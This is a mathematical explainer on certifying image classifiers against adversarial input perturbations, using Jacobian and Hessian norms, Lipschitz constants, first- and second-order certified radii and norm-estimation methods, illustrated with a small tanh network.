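# Bounding a neural network's sensitivity to input changes with Jacobian and Hessian spectral norms

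## What is being bounded, and the mathematics it needs

A neural network classifier turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A proven bound limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by at most a given distance. It holds for every such change, including those nobody thought to test. These bounds come from the network's derivatives with respect to its input. The first derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives the rate at which the scores change. The second derivatives form the Hessian, which gives the rate at which the Jacobian changes. A norm reduces each collection of derivatives to a single worst-case number.

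The worry about worst cases dates from an experiment by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, on every network, they found a change that was hard to see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, brought a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, still left about half the digits correctly classified. Testing with random noise therefore reveals very little about the worst direction.

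### Perturbations and their length

A perturbation δ changes the input of a network f from x to x + δ. Deciding whether δ is small requires a measure of its length, and two are common. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the largest-coordinate length is the largest absolute entry. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) treats both as p-norms, with p = 2 and p = ∞. In high dimensions the two can rank perturbations in opposite orders. For example, adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a small digit image gives a largest-coordinate length of 0.1 and a Euclidean length of 2.8, while adding 1 to a single pixel gives a length of 1 on both measures.

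A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two scores is small enough for hand calculation:

f(x) = V tanh(Wx)

Here W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and V has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, and it acts on each hidden unit separately. Written out, the two scores are

f₁(x) = tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂)

f₂(x) = −tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂)

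For the input x = (0.5, 0.5), the hidden units receive Wx = (1, 0). Tanh turns these values into about 0.762 and 0, and the scores are 0.762 and −0.762, so the network predicts class 1.

### Singular values and the spectral norm

Multiplying by a matrix stretches some directions more than others. The tips of all two-dimensional vectors of length 1 form a circle, which a 2 by 2 matrix turns into an ellipse. The matrix's two singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's long and short axes. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so it is the most the matrix can stretch a unit vector. The same definition applies in higher dimensions, where the circle becomes a sphere and the ellipse an ellipsoid.

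W and V each have perpendicular rows of length √2. Each matrix therefore maps the unit circle to a circle of radius √2, so both of its singular values are √2.

The spectral norm applies when inputs and outputs are both measured by Euclidean length. If both are instead measured by their largest absolute coordinate, the matching matrix norm is the largest sum of absolute values along any row, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains. For W that sum is 2, while the spectral norm is √2. Two cruder measures, the Frobenius norm and the max-entry norm, are popular because they don't require computing singular values. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries, or smaller than the max-entry norm, which is the largest absolute entry. For W, the Frobenius norm is 2 and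 the max-entry norm is 1.

### The Jacobian and the Hessian

The entry in row i and column j of the input Jacobian J(x) is the rate at which score i changes as input j changes. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* introduces the matrix through the approximation f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ for a small perturbation δ. To first order, the spectral norm of J(x) is the most the scores can move per unit of Euclidean input movement.

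The chain rule makes the Jacobian of a layered network a product of the layers' own Jacobians, each taken at the values that its layer receives. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, build their analysis on this product. For the example it reads J = VDW, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of tanh at the two hidden inputs. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), which is about 0.42 at z = 1 and exactly 1 at z = 0. Multiplying out gives a Jacobian with rows

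(1.42, −0.58) and (0.58, −1.42)

V and W each stretch every direction by √2, so the singular values of J are 2 and 0.84, twice the entries of D. A step along (1, −1) changes the scores at the maximum rate of 2 and raises both by the same amount. A step along (1, 1) changes them at a rate of 0.84, raising one and lowering the other.

For a single score, the input Hessian is a square matrix with a row and a column for each input. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope along input j changes as input k changes. Its spectral norm is the greatest curvature of the score along any straight line through x. With several scores, each has its own Hessian, and stacking these matrices gives a three-way array, or tensor. The example has two scores and two inputs, so its tensor is 2 by 2 by 2. The tensor spectral norm, which generalises the matrix one, is the largest number that can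 result from multiplying the tensor by a unit vector along each of its three modes.

### The Lipschitz constant and the layer-by-layer bound

A derivative at one input describes the function only near that input. The Lipschitz constant covers finite distances. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. A global constant covers every possible input, while a local one covers a stated region. If the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region (strictly, the supremum). Luo and colleagues state this for one output. For several outputs, an argument by Sokolić and colleagues shows that the Lipschitz constant is at most the largest Jacobian norm, which is the bound a guarantee needs. The output change between two points is the average Jacobian along the line joining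 them, applied to the input change, and this average cannot stretch a vector by more than the largest Jacobian norm on the line. The Lipschitz constant of the first derivative is called the curvature constant, and it limits the spectral norm of the Hessian in the same way.

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the global constant layer by layer. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of a and the next by at most b, together they stretch them by at most ab. The most a linear layer can stretch distances is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and the ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches them. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the bounds on eight layers range from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 793,000, which allows an input change of length 0.001 to move the output by as much as 793. This bound is useless as a guarantee.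 Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds don't show that they exist.

On the example network, the same method gives the exact global Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope of tanh is 1, so the upper bound is √2 × 1 × √2 = 2. The Jacobian at (0.5, 0.5) already has norm 2, so the constant must equal 2. The bound is rarely this tight for deep networks, because the directions that one layer stretches most are seldom the ones that the next layer stretches most.

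### Margin and distance to the boundary

The margin against a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's score. The prediction stays the same as long as the margin against every rival is positive. In the example, the tanh(x₁ − x₂) terms cancel, leaving a margin of 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂), which is about 1.523 at (0.5, 0.5).

The margin is zero exactly where x₁ + x₂ = 0, so that line is the decision boundary. Its nearest point to (0.5, 0.5) is the origin, at a Euclidean distance of about 0.707. For most networks, the true distance to the boundary is far too hard to compute, so methods instead compute a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. At this input, any correct method must certify a radius of 0.707 or less, and better methods certify a radius closer to 0.707.

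Terminology differs between papers. Luo and colleagues call the gap between scores the "class margin" and the distance to the boundary the "input margin", while Sokolić and colleagues call the gap the "score" and the distance the "classification margin". They warn that a large gap does not imply a large distance. In the example, multiplying every entry of V by 10 increases the gap from 1.523 to 15.23 but leaves the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 0 where it was. The Jacobian also grows tenfold, which is why certified radii depend on the ratio of the two.

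### Derivatives over inputs and derivatives over weights

All of these derivatives hold the weights fixed and vary the input. Training holds the inputs fixed and varies the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training labels. Derivatives with respect to the weights are also called Jacobians and Hessians. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) takes its Jacobian and three-way Hessian over the network's parameters. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) is easier to misread, because it concerns resistance to input changes but uses the Hessian of the loss over the weights. In the example network, which has eight weights and two inputs, the two kinds of Hessian can be distinguished by size, since the loss Hessian over the weights is 8 by 8 and the input Hessian of a score is 2 by 2.

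The loss Hessian over the weights can also change while every derivative with respect to the input stays the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They took a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplied the first layer's weights by a positive number α and divided the second layer's by α. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function, with the same input derivatives. But the Hessian's first-layer block is multiplied by 1/α², which is 100 for α = 0.1. At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, some choice of α makes its spectral norm as large as one likes.

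In a linear model, a change to the input can have the same effect as a change to the weights. This suggests that a network at a flat minimum, where small weight changes barely affect the loss, should also resist input perturbations. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tried to make this precise for deep networks in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, using the curvature of the loss over the last layer's weights. They concluded that flatness gives robustness only near the point where it is measured. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

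Even the local guarantee does not hold as they derived it. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, attributes this to a missing first-order term. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient over the weights averages zero across the training set, but it need not be zero for any single example, and neither need the slope of the loss along the input. The counterexample has one input feature and three training examples, all at input 1, two from class 1 and one from class 0. The best fit gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss for class 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the curvature formula allows. For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.0299, and the step of 0.01 is well inside it. Opazo also found that, on internal features of five trained image classifiers, a radius computed from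 curvature alone let the loss exceed a tolerance of 0.10 for 24% of the model–image pairs.

### Choices to make before computing a bound

The first step is to specify which output is being bounded, which can be the raw scores, the softmax probabilities, a margin or the loss. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* uses the raw scores, whereas Sokolić and colleagues include softmax as the last layer, so Jacobian norms from the two are not comparable. Luo and colleagues put the Lipschitz constant of softmax at 1/2, so the probabilities move at most half as far as the scores. The margin is usually the better target for a guarantee about predictions. In the example, moving the input in the direction that changes the scores most raises both scores equally, so it cannot change the prediction.

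The norm should match the perturbations that matter in the application. Largest-coordinate length suits small changes that may affect every pixel, while Euclidean length limits the combined size of the changes. Distances in the two norms are not interchangeable. In the example, the decision boundary is 0.707 away in Euclidean length and 0.5 away in largest-coordinate length.

Computing a norm at a single input takes little compute, but it guarantees nothing about the inputs around it. At (0.5, 0.5) the example's margin shrinks at a rate of about 1.19 per unit of distance towards the boundary. At that rate the margin of 1.523 would last for a distance of 1.28. The true distance is 0.707, because tanh gets steeper on the way, so extrapolating from the single input overstates the safe distance by about 80%. A guarantee needs a region bound, an upper limit that holds at every input in a stated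 region. Some methods give this as an entrywise bound, with a separate limit for each entry of the Jacobian or Hessian. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that global bounds can grow exponentially with depth while the gradients near a given input may be far smaller, which is a reason to bound them over a small region around that input.

Methods also differ in the order of the derivatives they bound. A first-order method needs an upper limit on the Jacobian norm across the whole region. A second-order method uses the Jacobian measured at x and needs an upper limit only on the Hessian norm, which controls how much the Jacobian can change across the region. The second-order bound can be tighter at short distances, but it requires a smooth activation such as tanh. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero while its second derivative is zero on both sides, so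 a Hessian computed away from the jump does not account for it.

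## Turning derivative bounds into a guarantee

A derivative bound limits how fast the scores change. Integrating it along a step of a given length limits their total change, as a guarantee requires. If the resulting limit on the change in the margin is smaller than the margin, the step cannot change the prediction.

### From a rate of change to a total change

Suppose the input moves from x to x + δ in a straight line, and let t be the fraction of the way covered. At each point the scores change at a rate of J(x + tδ)δ, so the total change is

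f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ)δ dt

The length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths, and a matrix stretches δ by at most its spectral norm. Writing ‖·‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector and the spectral norm of a matrix, this gives the first-order bound:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ (supremum of ‖J(x + tδ)‖ for t from 0 to 1) × ‖δ‖

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a shorter proof for a single output, such as the margin. By the mean value theorem, the change in the output equals the dot product of δ and the gradient at some point on the segment. With several outputs, that point can differ from one output to the next, so the proof needs the integral.

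The Jacobian at x is only the first value in the integral, and it can be far smaller than the others. In the example network, tanh is almost flat at the input (5, 5), where the margin is 2 and its gradient has a length of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing the margin by this length gives a supposedly safe distance of about 86 million, but the decision boundary is 7.07 away. At (0.5, 0.5), the same division gives 1.28, but a step of length 1 towards the boundary reduces the margin to −0.784. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, reject the gradient at the input as a measure of robustness because it can give a false sense of security. Since an attacker can choose any direction, the region bound has to cover a whole ball around x.

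### Bounding the margin instead of the whole output

The first-order bound limits the movement of all the scores together, but a prediction depends only on differences between scores. Suppose the whole output has Lipschitz constant S. The change in the margin is the change in the predicted class's score minus the change in the rival's. That is the product of the vector of score changes with a vector that has 1 in the predicted class's place, −1 in the rival's and 0 elsewhere. This second vector has length √2, so

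change in margin ≤ √2 × S × ‖δ‖

Equality holds only when the predicted score falls and the rival score rises by the same amount, with every other score unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive the factor equivalently by maximising |a| + |b| subject to a² + b² ≤ (S‖δ‖)².

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) gives each difference between two scores its own Lipschitz constant, and shows that bounding the change in the whole output instead never gives a larger radius. In the example, the Jacobian at (0.5, 0.5) has a norm of 2, which comes from a direction that does not change the margin. Multiplying this norm by √2 gives a rate of 2.828 for the margin, but the margin's gradient there has a length of only 1.188.

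The margin's own global constant, however, is also 2.828. At the origin both hidden units have slope 1, so the Jacobian stretches every direction by a factor of 2, including the direction (1, 1) that moves the scores apart. In this example, bounding the margin has an advantage only in methods that use information about the neighbourhood of x.

A cruder method bounds each score separately and adds the two Lipschitz constants. This allows for the predicted score falling and the rival score rising as fast as each can, even if no single perturbation does both. In the example, each score has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the sum is 4 and the certified radius drops from 0.539 to 0.381. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) starts from this assumption, then replaces the sum with a Lipschitz constant for the margin.

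Many networks end in a linear layer, which makes the margin's Lipschitz constant easy to bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer by the length of the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. In the example, these numbers are √2 and 2, which again gives 2.828. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also describes a check that uses a separate margin constant for each rival class.

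### First-order certified radii

Let m be the margin at x against one rival, and let L be the margin's global Lipschitz constant, or any upper limit on it. After a perturbation δ the margin is at least m − L‖δ‖, which stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < m / L

When there are several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of these ratios. In the example, the radius is 1.523 / 2.828 = 0.539, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.707.

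Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking* that, once L is known, computing the radius for a new input takes only one evaluation of the network. They also point out that the certificate concerns stability, not correctness. If the network is confidently wrong about x, the certificate proves that it stays wrong throughout the ball.

A global constant has to cover the steepest place anywhere in the input space, even if x is nowhere near it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, object that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. The transitions would determine the global constant and ruin the guarantee for inputs far away. Their theorem therefore uses the largest gradient norm of the margin within a distance R of x.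 Calling this G(R), the certified radius for one rival is

r = max over R > 0 of min(R, m / G(R))

The proof integrates the gradient of the margin along the segment, as above. If δ is no longer than R, the whole segment lies in the ball where G(R) bounds the gradient, so changing the class takes a step of at least m / G(R). G(R) doesn't bound the gradient outside that ball, so the formula caps the radius at R. Any R gives a valid guarantee, so one can try several and keep the largest radius. Increasing R raises the cap but lowers m / G(R) as the ball takes in steeper regions. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the search for the largest gradient can leave out inputs beyond that range.

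In the example, G(R) is 2.828 times the slope of tanh at 1 − √2R, its input at the point of the ball nearest the boundary. The two terms in the minimum are equal at R = 0.562. This radius is only slightly larger than the global radius of 0.539, because the margin is steepest on the decision boundary and the ball nearly reaches it. At (5, 5), the ball can grow much larger before it reaches a steep region, so the local radius is 5.86, compared with a global radius of 0.707.

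A local Lipschitz constant is never larger than the global one, but *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) argues that certification with local constants has the same basic limitations as certification with the global one. If the ball around x contains a point where the network is as steep as it is anywhere in the input space, the two constants are equal and certify the same radius.

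The reported gains are larger on trained networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) tries eight values of R, from 1/2 down to 1/256. For its first test point, the certified radius grows from 0.0115 at R = 1/2 to 0.0145 at R = 1/32. It reaches its cap of 0.0156 at R = 1/64, then falls to 0.0078 at R = 1/128. The largest radius is 5.4 times the 0.0029 obtained from a simple global bound. Across the first seven test points, the improvement ranges from 4.8 to 6.8 times. Hein and Andriushchenko likewise found local bounds up to 8 times smaller than the global bounds from Szegedy and colleagues' method.

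These comparisons probably overstate what locality itself contributes, because their global bounds are loose. For the first *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* test point, about two thirds of the improvement is already present at R = 1/2, where the radius is 3.9 times the global one. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to separate the sources of error on an ordinary network. Their computed bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant, which was only 1.13 times their estimate of the local one. The smallest successful perturbation their attack found was 1.82 times the radius from the local constant. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that computing L more tightly matters far more than the choice between the two formulas.

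Searching for large gradients cannot guarantee a valid G(R), because the search can miss the steepest point in the ball. The estimate of G(R) may then be too small and the radius too large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a score called CLEVER, which samples gradient norms in the ball and fits a statistical distribution to estimate their maximum. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports an objection by Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher, that the result is only a statistical approximation to a lower bound.

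### The second-order bound

The first-order bound treats the network as if it could change at its maximum rate from the first moment of the step. When the Jacobian at x is small, that is pessimistic, since it takes some distance for the Jacobian to grow. The second-order bound accounts for this by separating the Jacobian at x from the rest of the integral:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = J(x)δ + ∫₀¹ (J(x + tδ) − J(x))δ dt

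Let K be the curvature constant, the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian. At a fraction t of the way, the Jacobian differs from J(x) by at most Kt‖δ‖. The remaining integral therefore has length at most K‖δ‖² times the integral of t from 0 to 1, which is 1/2, so

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖J(x)δ‖ + (K/2)‖δ‖²

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) applies this argument to the margin. The argument requires the gradient to be Lipschitz, but the second derivative need not exist everywhere. For example, the ELU activation equals z for positive z and, in its usual form, eᶻ − 1 for negative z, so its slope is continuous at zero but its second derivative jumps there.

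From here on, K is the curvature constant of the margin and g is the length of its gradient at x. After a perturbation of length r, the margin is at least m − gr − (K/2)r². Setting this to zero and taking the positive solution gives the second-order certified radius:

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K

If there are several rival classes, the smallest r applies. In the example, g is 1.188. The spectral norm of the margin's Hessian is 4 times the absolute second derivative of tanh. This derivative is at most 0.770 in absolute value, so K = 3.079. The formula then gives r = 0.681, which is 96% of the true distance. For deep networks, K has to come from a bound computed through the layers. Singla and Feizi had earlier computed a curvature-based radius by numerical optimisation. Entesari and colleagues use a closed formula, but Weng and colleagues had published essentially the same one in 2018, with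 K valid only within a ball of radius R and the result capped at R.

Entesari and colleagues also give the condition under which the second-order radius is at least as large as a first-order radius r₁:

K ≤ 2(m − g r₁) / r₁²

This follows from the quadratic. The expression m − gr − (K/2)r² is positive below the second-order radius and negative above it, so r₁ is no larger than that radius exactly when the expression is at least zero at r₁. For a single rival with r₁ = m / L, the condition simplifies to

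K ≤ 2L(L − g) / m

So the second-order bound helps most when the margin is small and the gradient at x is well below its global maximum. In the example, the right-hand side is 6.09, about twice the actual K. If g equals L, the right-hand side is zero, and the second-order bound cannot improve on the first-order one unless the function is linear.

Bounding the whole output would put the example in that position. Its Jacobian already has the maximum norm of 2 at (0.5, 0.5), so the curvature term only adds to the bound. The second-order radius would fall to 0.435, smaller than the global first-order radius.

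The curvature constant can also be local. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, take K(R), the largest Hessian norm of the margin within R of x, and extend Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem to

r = max over R > 0 of min(R, m / (g + R K(R)/2))

If K(R) is constant, this reduces to the closed formula. Mustafa and colleagues note that only the curvature of the difference between two scores matters, so both scores may curve sharply as long as they curve in the same way.

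For the example network, the different methods give these distances:

| Method | Input (0.5, 0.5) | Input (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin divided by gradient at x (no guarantee) | 1.282 | 86 million |
| First-order, global constant | 0.539 | 0.707 |
| First-order, local constant | 0.562 | 5.86 |
| Second-order, global curvature constant | 0.681 | 1.14 |
| Second-order, local curvature constant | 0.681 | 5.18 |
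| True distance to the boundary | 0.707 | 7.07 |

No formula is best at both inputs. Around (5, 5), the curvature is close to zero until near the edge of the ball, where it rises steeply. The second-order bound uses the highest curvature in the ball for the entire step, so it overstates how much the gradient can grow. Every certificate in the table is valid, so one can compute several and use the largest.

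Weng and colleagues compared first- and second-order estimates on a seven-layer tanh network that classifies small colour images. The second-order estimate was larger for 82% of images against the class with the second-highest score, 24% against a random class, and 46% against the least likely class. The first result fits the condition above, since the second-highest class has the smallest margin. But the percentage is higher for the least likely class than for a random class, even though the least likely class has the larger margin, so margin size cannot be the whole explanation. All of these numbers come from sampling, so they compare estimates rather than proven radii.

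The same inequality, turned round, can prove that an adversarial example exists. If the margin falls at rate g at x and its gradient can change only slowly, a step in the steepest direction must reach the boundary. Entesari and colleagues show that this happens within a distance of

(g − √(g² − 2Km)) / K

provided that g² is at least 2Km. At (0.5, 0.5) this condition fails, so the formula gives no answer. At (0.05, 0.05), much nearer the boundary, the two formulas together place the true distance between 0.0686 and 0.0742, and it is in fact 0.0707. On a network that classified 56.19% of 10,000 test images correctly, Entesari and colleagues proved that 645 of the correctly classified images had an adversarial example within a distance of 36/255. This capped the network's robust accuracy at that distance at 49.74%. Their certificates showed that it was at least 47.16%.

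Both radii increase further with what Entesari and colleagues call anchored constants. An ordinary Lipschitz constant must hold for every pair of inputs, but a certificate for x only needs a bound for pairs that include x. Fixing one point at x gives a smaller constant and keeps the proof valid. For tanh at 2, the anchored constant is below 0.582, while the ordinary one is 1. In the example at (0.5, 0.5), anchoring raises the global first-order radius from 0.539 to 0.660 and the second-order radius from 0.681 to 0.692.

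### Other measures of perturbation length

All of these radii are Euclidean. To measure perturbations in another p-norm, the proofs use Hölder's inequality in place of the step that multiplies two Euclidean lengths. The inner product of a gradient and δ is then at most the p-norm of δ times the gradient's q-norm, called the dual norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, since p and q are both 2. When p is infinite, the p-norm of δ is its largest absolute coordinate, and q is 1, so the dual norm of the gradient is the sum of its absolute entries.

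The radius formulas stay the same, except that L, G(R) and g are measured in the dual norm, and K becomes the most the gradient's dual norm can change per unit of p-norm distance. Weng and colleagues' theorem as printed has g in the p-norm, but their proof uses the dual norm. If the whole output has Lipschitz constant S, with inputs and outputs both in the p-norm, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), as Fazlyab and colleagues derive. For largest-coordinate length this is 2, because one score can fall by S‖δ‖ while the other rises by the same amount.

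A Euclidean radius r also guarantees a largest-coordinate radius of r/√d, because a vector with d entries has Euclidean length at most √d times its largest absolute entry. In the example, this converts 0.539 to 0.381, which matches the direct calculation (1.523 divided by 4). The true largest-coordinate distance is 0.5.

That agreement occurs only because the gradient of the example's margin has two equal entries. The general case is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where Hein and Andriushchenko's bound is exact and equals the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. The sum of the gradient's absolute entries ranges from 1 to √d times its Euclidean length. Conversion loses nothing when all the entries are equal in size, but the direct calculation gives a radius √d times larger when only one pixel has a nonzero gradient entry, a factor of 28 for images of 28 by 28 pixels.

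Tsuzuku and colleagues ran into this problem with a network for such images that they had trained to have large certified radii. Its median Euclidean radius was 1.02, which converts to a largest-coordinate radius of only 0.036. On the same architecture, Kolter and Wong had certified a largest-coordinate radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images, using a method designed for that norm. A vector's largest entry never exceeds its Euclidean length, so their certificate also covers a Euclidean radius of 0.1, but this is only about a tenth of the median that Tsuzuku and colleagues certified directly.

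## Measuring the Jacobian norm at a given input

The certified-radius formulas use two numbers that depend on the input x alone: the margin m and the length g of its gradient. Computing them takes only one run of the network for m and one backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, for g. The Jacobian of a single output such as the margin has only one row, so its spectral norm is the length of that row. With several outputs, the spectral norm takes more work to compute because it requires finding the input direction that changes the outputs most.

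### Power iteration

The direct method builds the Jacobian row by row, with one backward pass per output, and then computes its singular values. This is the simplest choice for 10 classes, but it takes 1,000 backward passes per image for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. Power iteration finds the largest singular value without forming the matrix.

It relies on two operations that automatic differentiation software provides. A Jacobian-vector product takes an input direction v and returns Jv, the rate at which the outputs change along v. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) puts its cost at one forward pass. A vector-Jacobian product takes a weight for each output, collected in a vector u, and returns Jᵀu, the gradient of the weighted sum of outputs. It costs one backward pass. The procedure alternates the two:

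1. Draw a random input direction v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute u = Jv. The length of u is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Compute Jᵀu and scale it to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The direction with the largest singular value therefore takes up a growing share of v.

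In the example network at (0.5, 0.5), the Jacobian J has rows (1.42, −0.58) and (0.58, −1.42). With v = (1, 0), the product Jv is (1.42, 0.58), and its length, 1.534, is the first estimate of the norm. Multiplying Jv by Jᵀ gives (2.353, −1.647), which is scaled to unit length to give the new v, (0.819, −0.574). The second estimate is 1.975. Another round changes v to (0.729, −0.685) and gives a third estimate of 1.9992. The true norm is 2, in the direction (0.707, −0.707).

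All three estimates are too low because each is the amount by which J stretches one particular unit vector, while the spectral norm is the most it stretches any unit vector. Apart from rounding error, an unfinished run can only underestimate the norm.

A common stopping rule ends power iteration when the relative change between successive estimates falls below a threshold. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule on a matrix related to the Jacobian. The rule can stop a run that is progressing slowly but has not converged. In the example, a run that starts exactly along (1, 1) returns 0.84 at every step, because that is the direction of the smaller singular value. If the start is a thousandth of a radian away from (1, 1), the first two estimates both round to 0.84, and a threshold of 0.001 ends the run there. A random start makes this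 unlikely, and running from several starts and keeping the largest result makes it even less likely. Keeping the largest result is safe because no run can overestimate the norm.

Ten rounds of power iteration take about ten forward and ten backward passes, so the method saves time only if the network has more than about 20 outputs.

### Estimating the Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm requires no search for a direction. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* estimates it from random projections. For a network with C outputs, draw a vector v uniformly from the unit sphere in the C-dimensional output space and compute Jᵀv with one backward pass. Then

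‖J‖_F² = C × (average of ‖Jᵀv‖² over all v)

The identity follows from symmetry. The squared entries of v add up to 1, so each averages 1/C, and the products of different entries average zero. The average of ‖Jᵀv‖² is therefore 1/C times the sum of the squared entries of J. In practice, one averages over a few sampled vectors. The paper's formula for this sample average omits the factor C, though its algorithm includes it. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used the same projection in training, without analysing its error.

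That error can be large. In the example, the squared Frobenius norm is 4.71, but a single projection can give anything from 1.41 to 8, with a standard deviation of 2.33. For any network, *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* proves that

variance / mean² ≤ 2(C − 1)/(C + 2)

With 10 classes, the standard deviation of one projection can reach 122% of the true value. It approaches this maximum when one singular value dominates, and it is zero when all C singular values are equal. Averaging n projections divides the standard deviation by √n, so in the worst case reducing the error to 10% takes about 150 projections, while ten backward passes would give the exact answer.

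For a single input and few classes, the random estimate saves too little computation to justify its error. It works well for averages over many inputs, because the errors partly cancel. For 100 images with similar norms, one projection per image gives the average squared norm to within about 12%, so methods that penalise the norm during training can use the estimate.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* also describes a version that projects from the input side. This version draws an input vector u with independent standard normal entries and averages ‖Ju‖², with no extra factor. Each sample needs only a forward pass, but in the example it is noisier, with a standard deviation of 122% of the true value instead of 50%.

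### Typical and worst directions

Suppose δ has a fixed length r and a uniformly random direction in d dimensions. By the same symmetry argument, the average squared change in the outputs is, to first order,

average of ‖Jδ‖² = r²‖J‖_F² / d

In the worst direction, the squared change is r²‖J‖². So the Frobenius norm divided by √d gives the typical effect of random noise, and the spectral norm gives the largest effect an attacker can achieve. In the example, these rates are 1.534 and 2, which are close because the network has only two inputs.

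The worst and typical output changes can be much further apart in a network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs. If one singular value of the Jacobian is 10 and the other nine are 0.1, the Frobenius norm is 10.005. A random perturbation of length 1 then changes the outputs by about 0.357, while the worst one changes them by 10, or 28 times as much. If all ten singular values are instead 3.164, the Frobenius norm and the typical change are the same, but the worst change is only 3.164. Measuring only the Frobenius norm, or testing only with random noise, would not distinguish these two networks.

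If a network has d inputs and C outputs, with C no larger than d, the ratio of the worst change to the typical one lies between √(d/C) and √d. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, the ratio is between 12 and 388. This gap helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found networks much more vulnerable to chosen perturbations than to random noise.

Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, proposes measuring typical sensitivity with spectral entropy, which describes how evenly the sum of the singular values is divided among them. The central theorem bounds the average squared change by r² times the exponential of the entropy, times a constant that depends only on the number of outputs. This bound cannot be right as stated, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 makes every output change ten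 times larger without changing the entropy. The Frobenius formula accounts for this scaling. On image classifiers, Katende found only weak image-by-image correlations between the entropy and how much the input gradient shifted under small perturbations.

### Jacobian norms and test accuracy

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) asked whether less sensitive networks do better on new data. Their largest experiment trained 335,671 fully connected image classifiers, 2 to 65 layers deep and 1 to 65,536 units wide, with different activations, optimisers and learning rates. They compared only networks that fitted their training images perfectly or almost perfectly, to separate generalisation from the ability to learn at all. This left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes.

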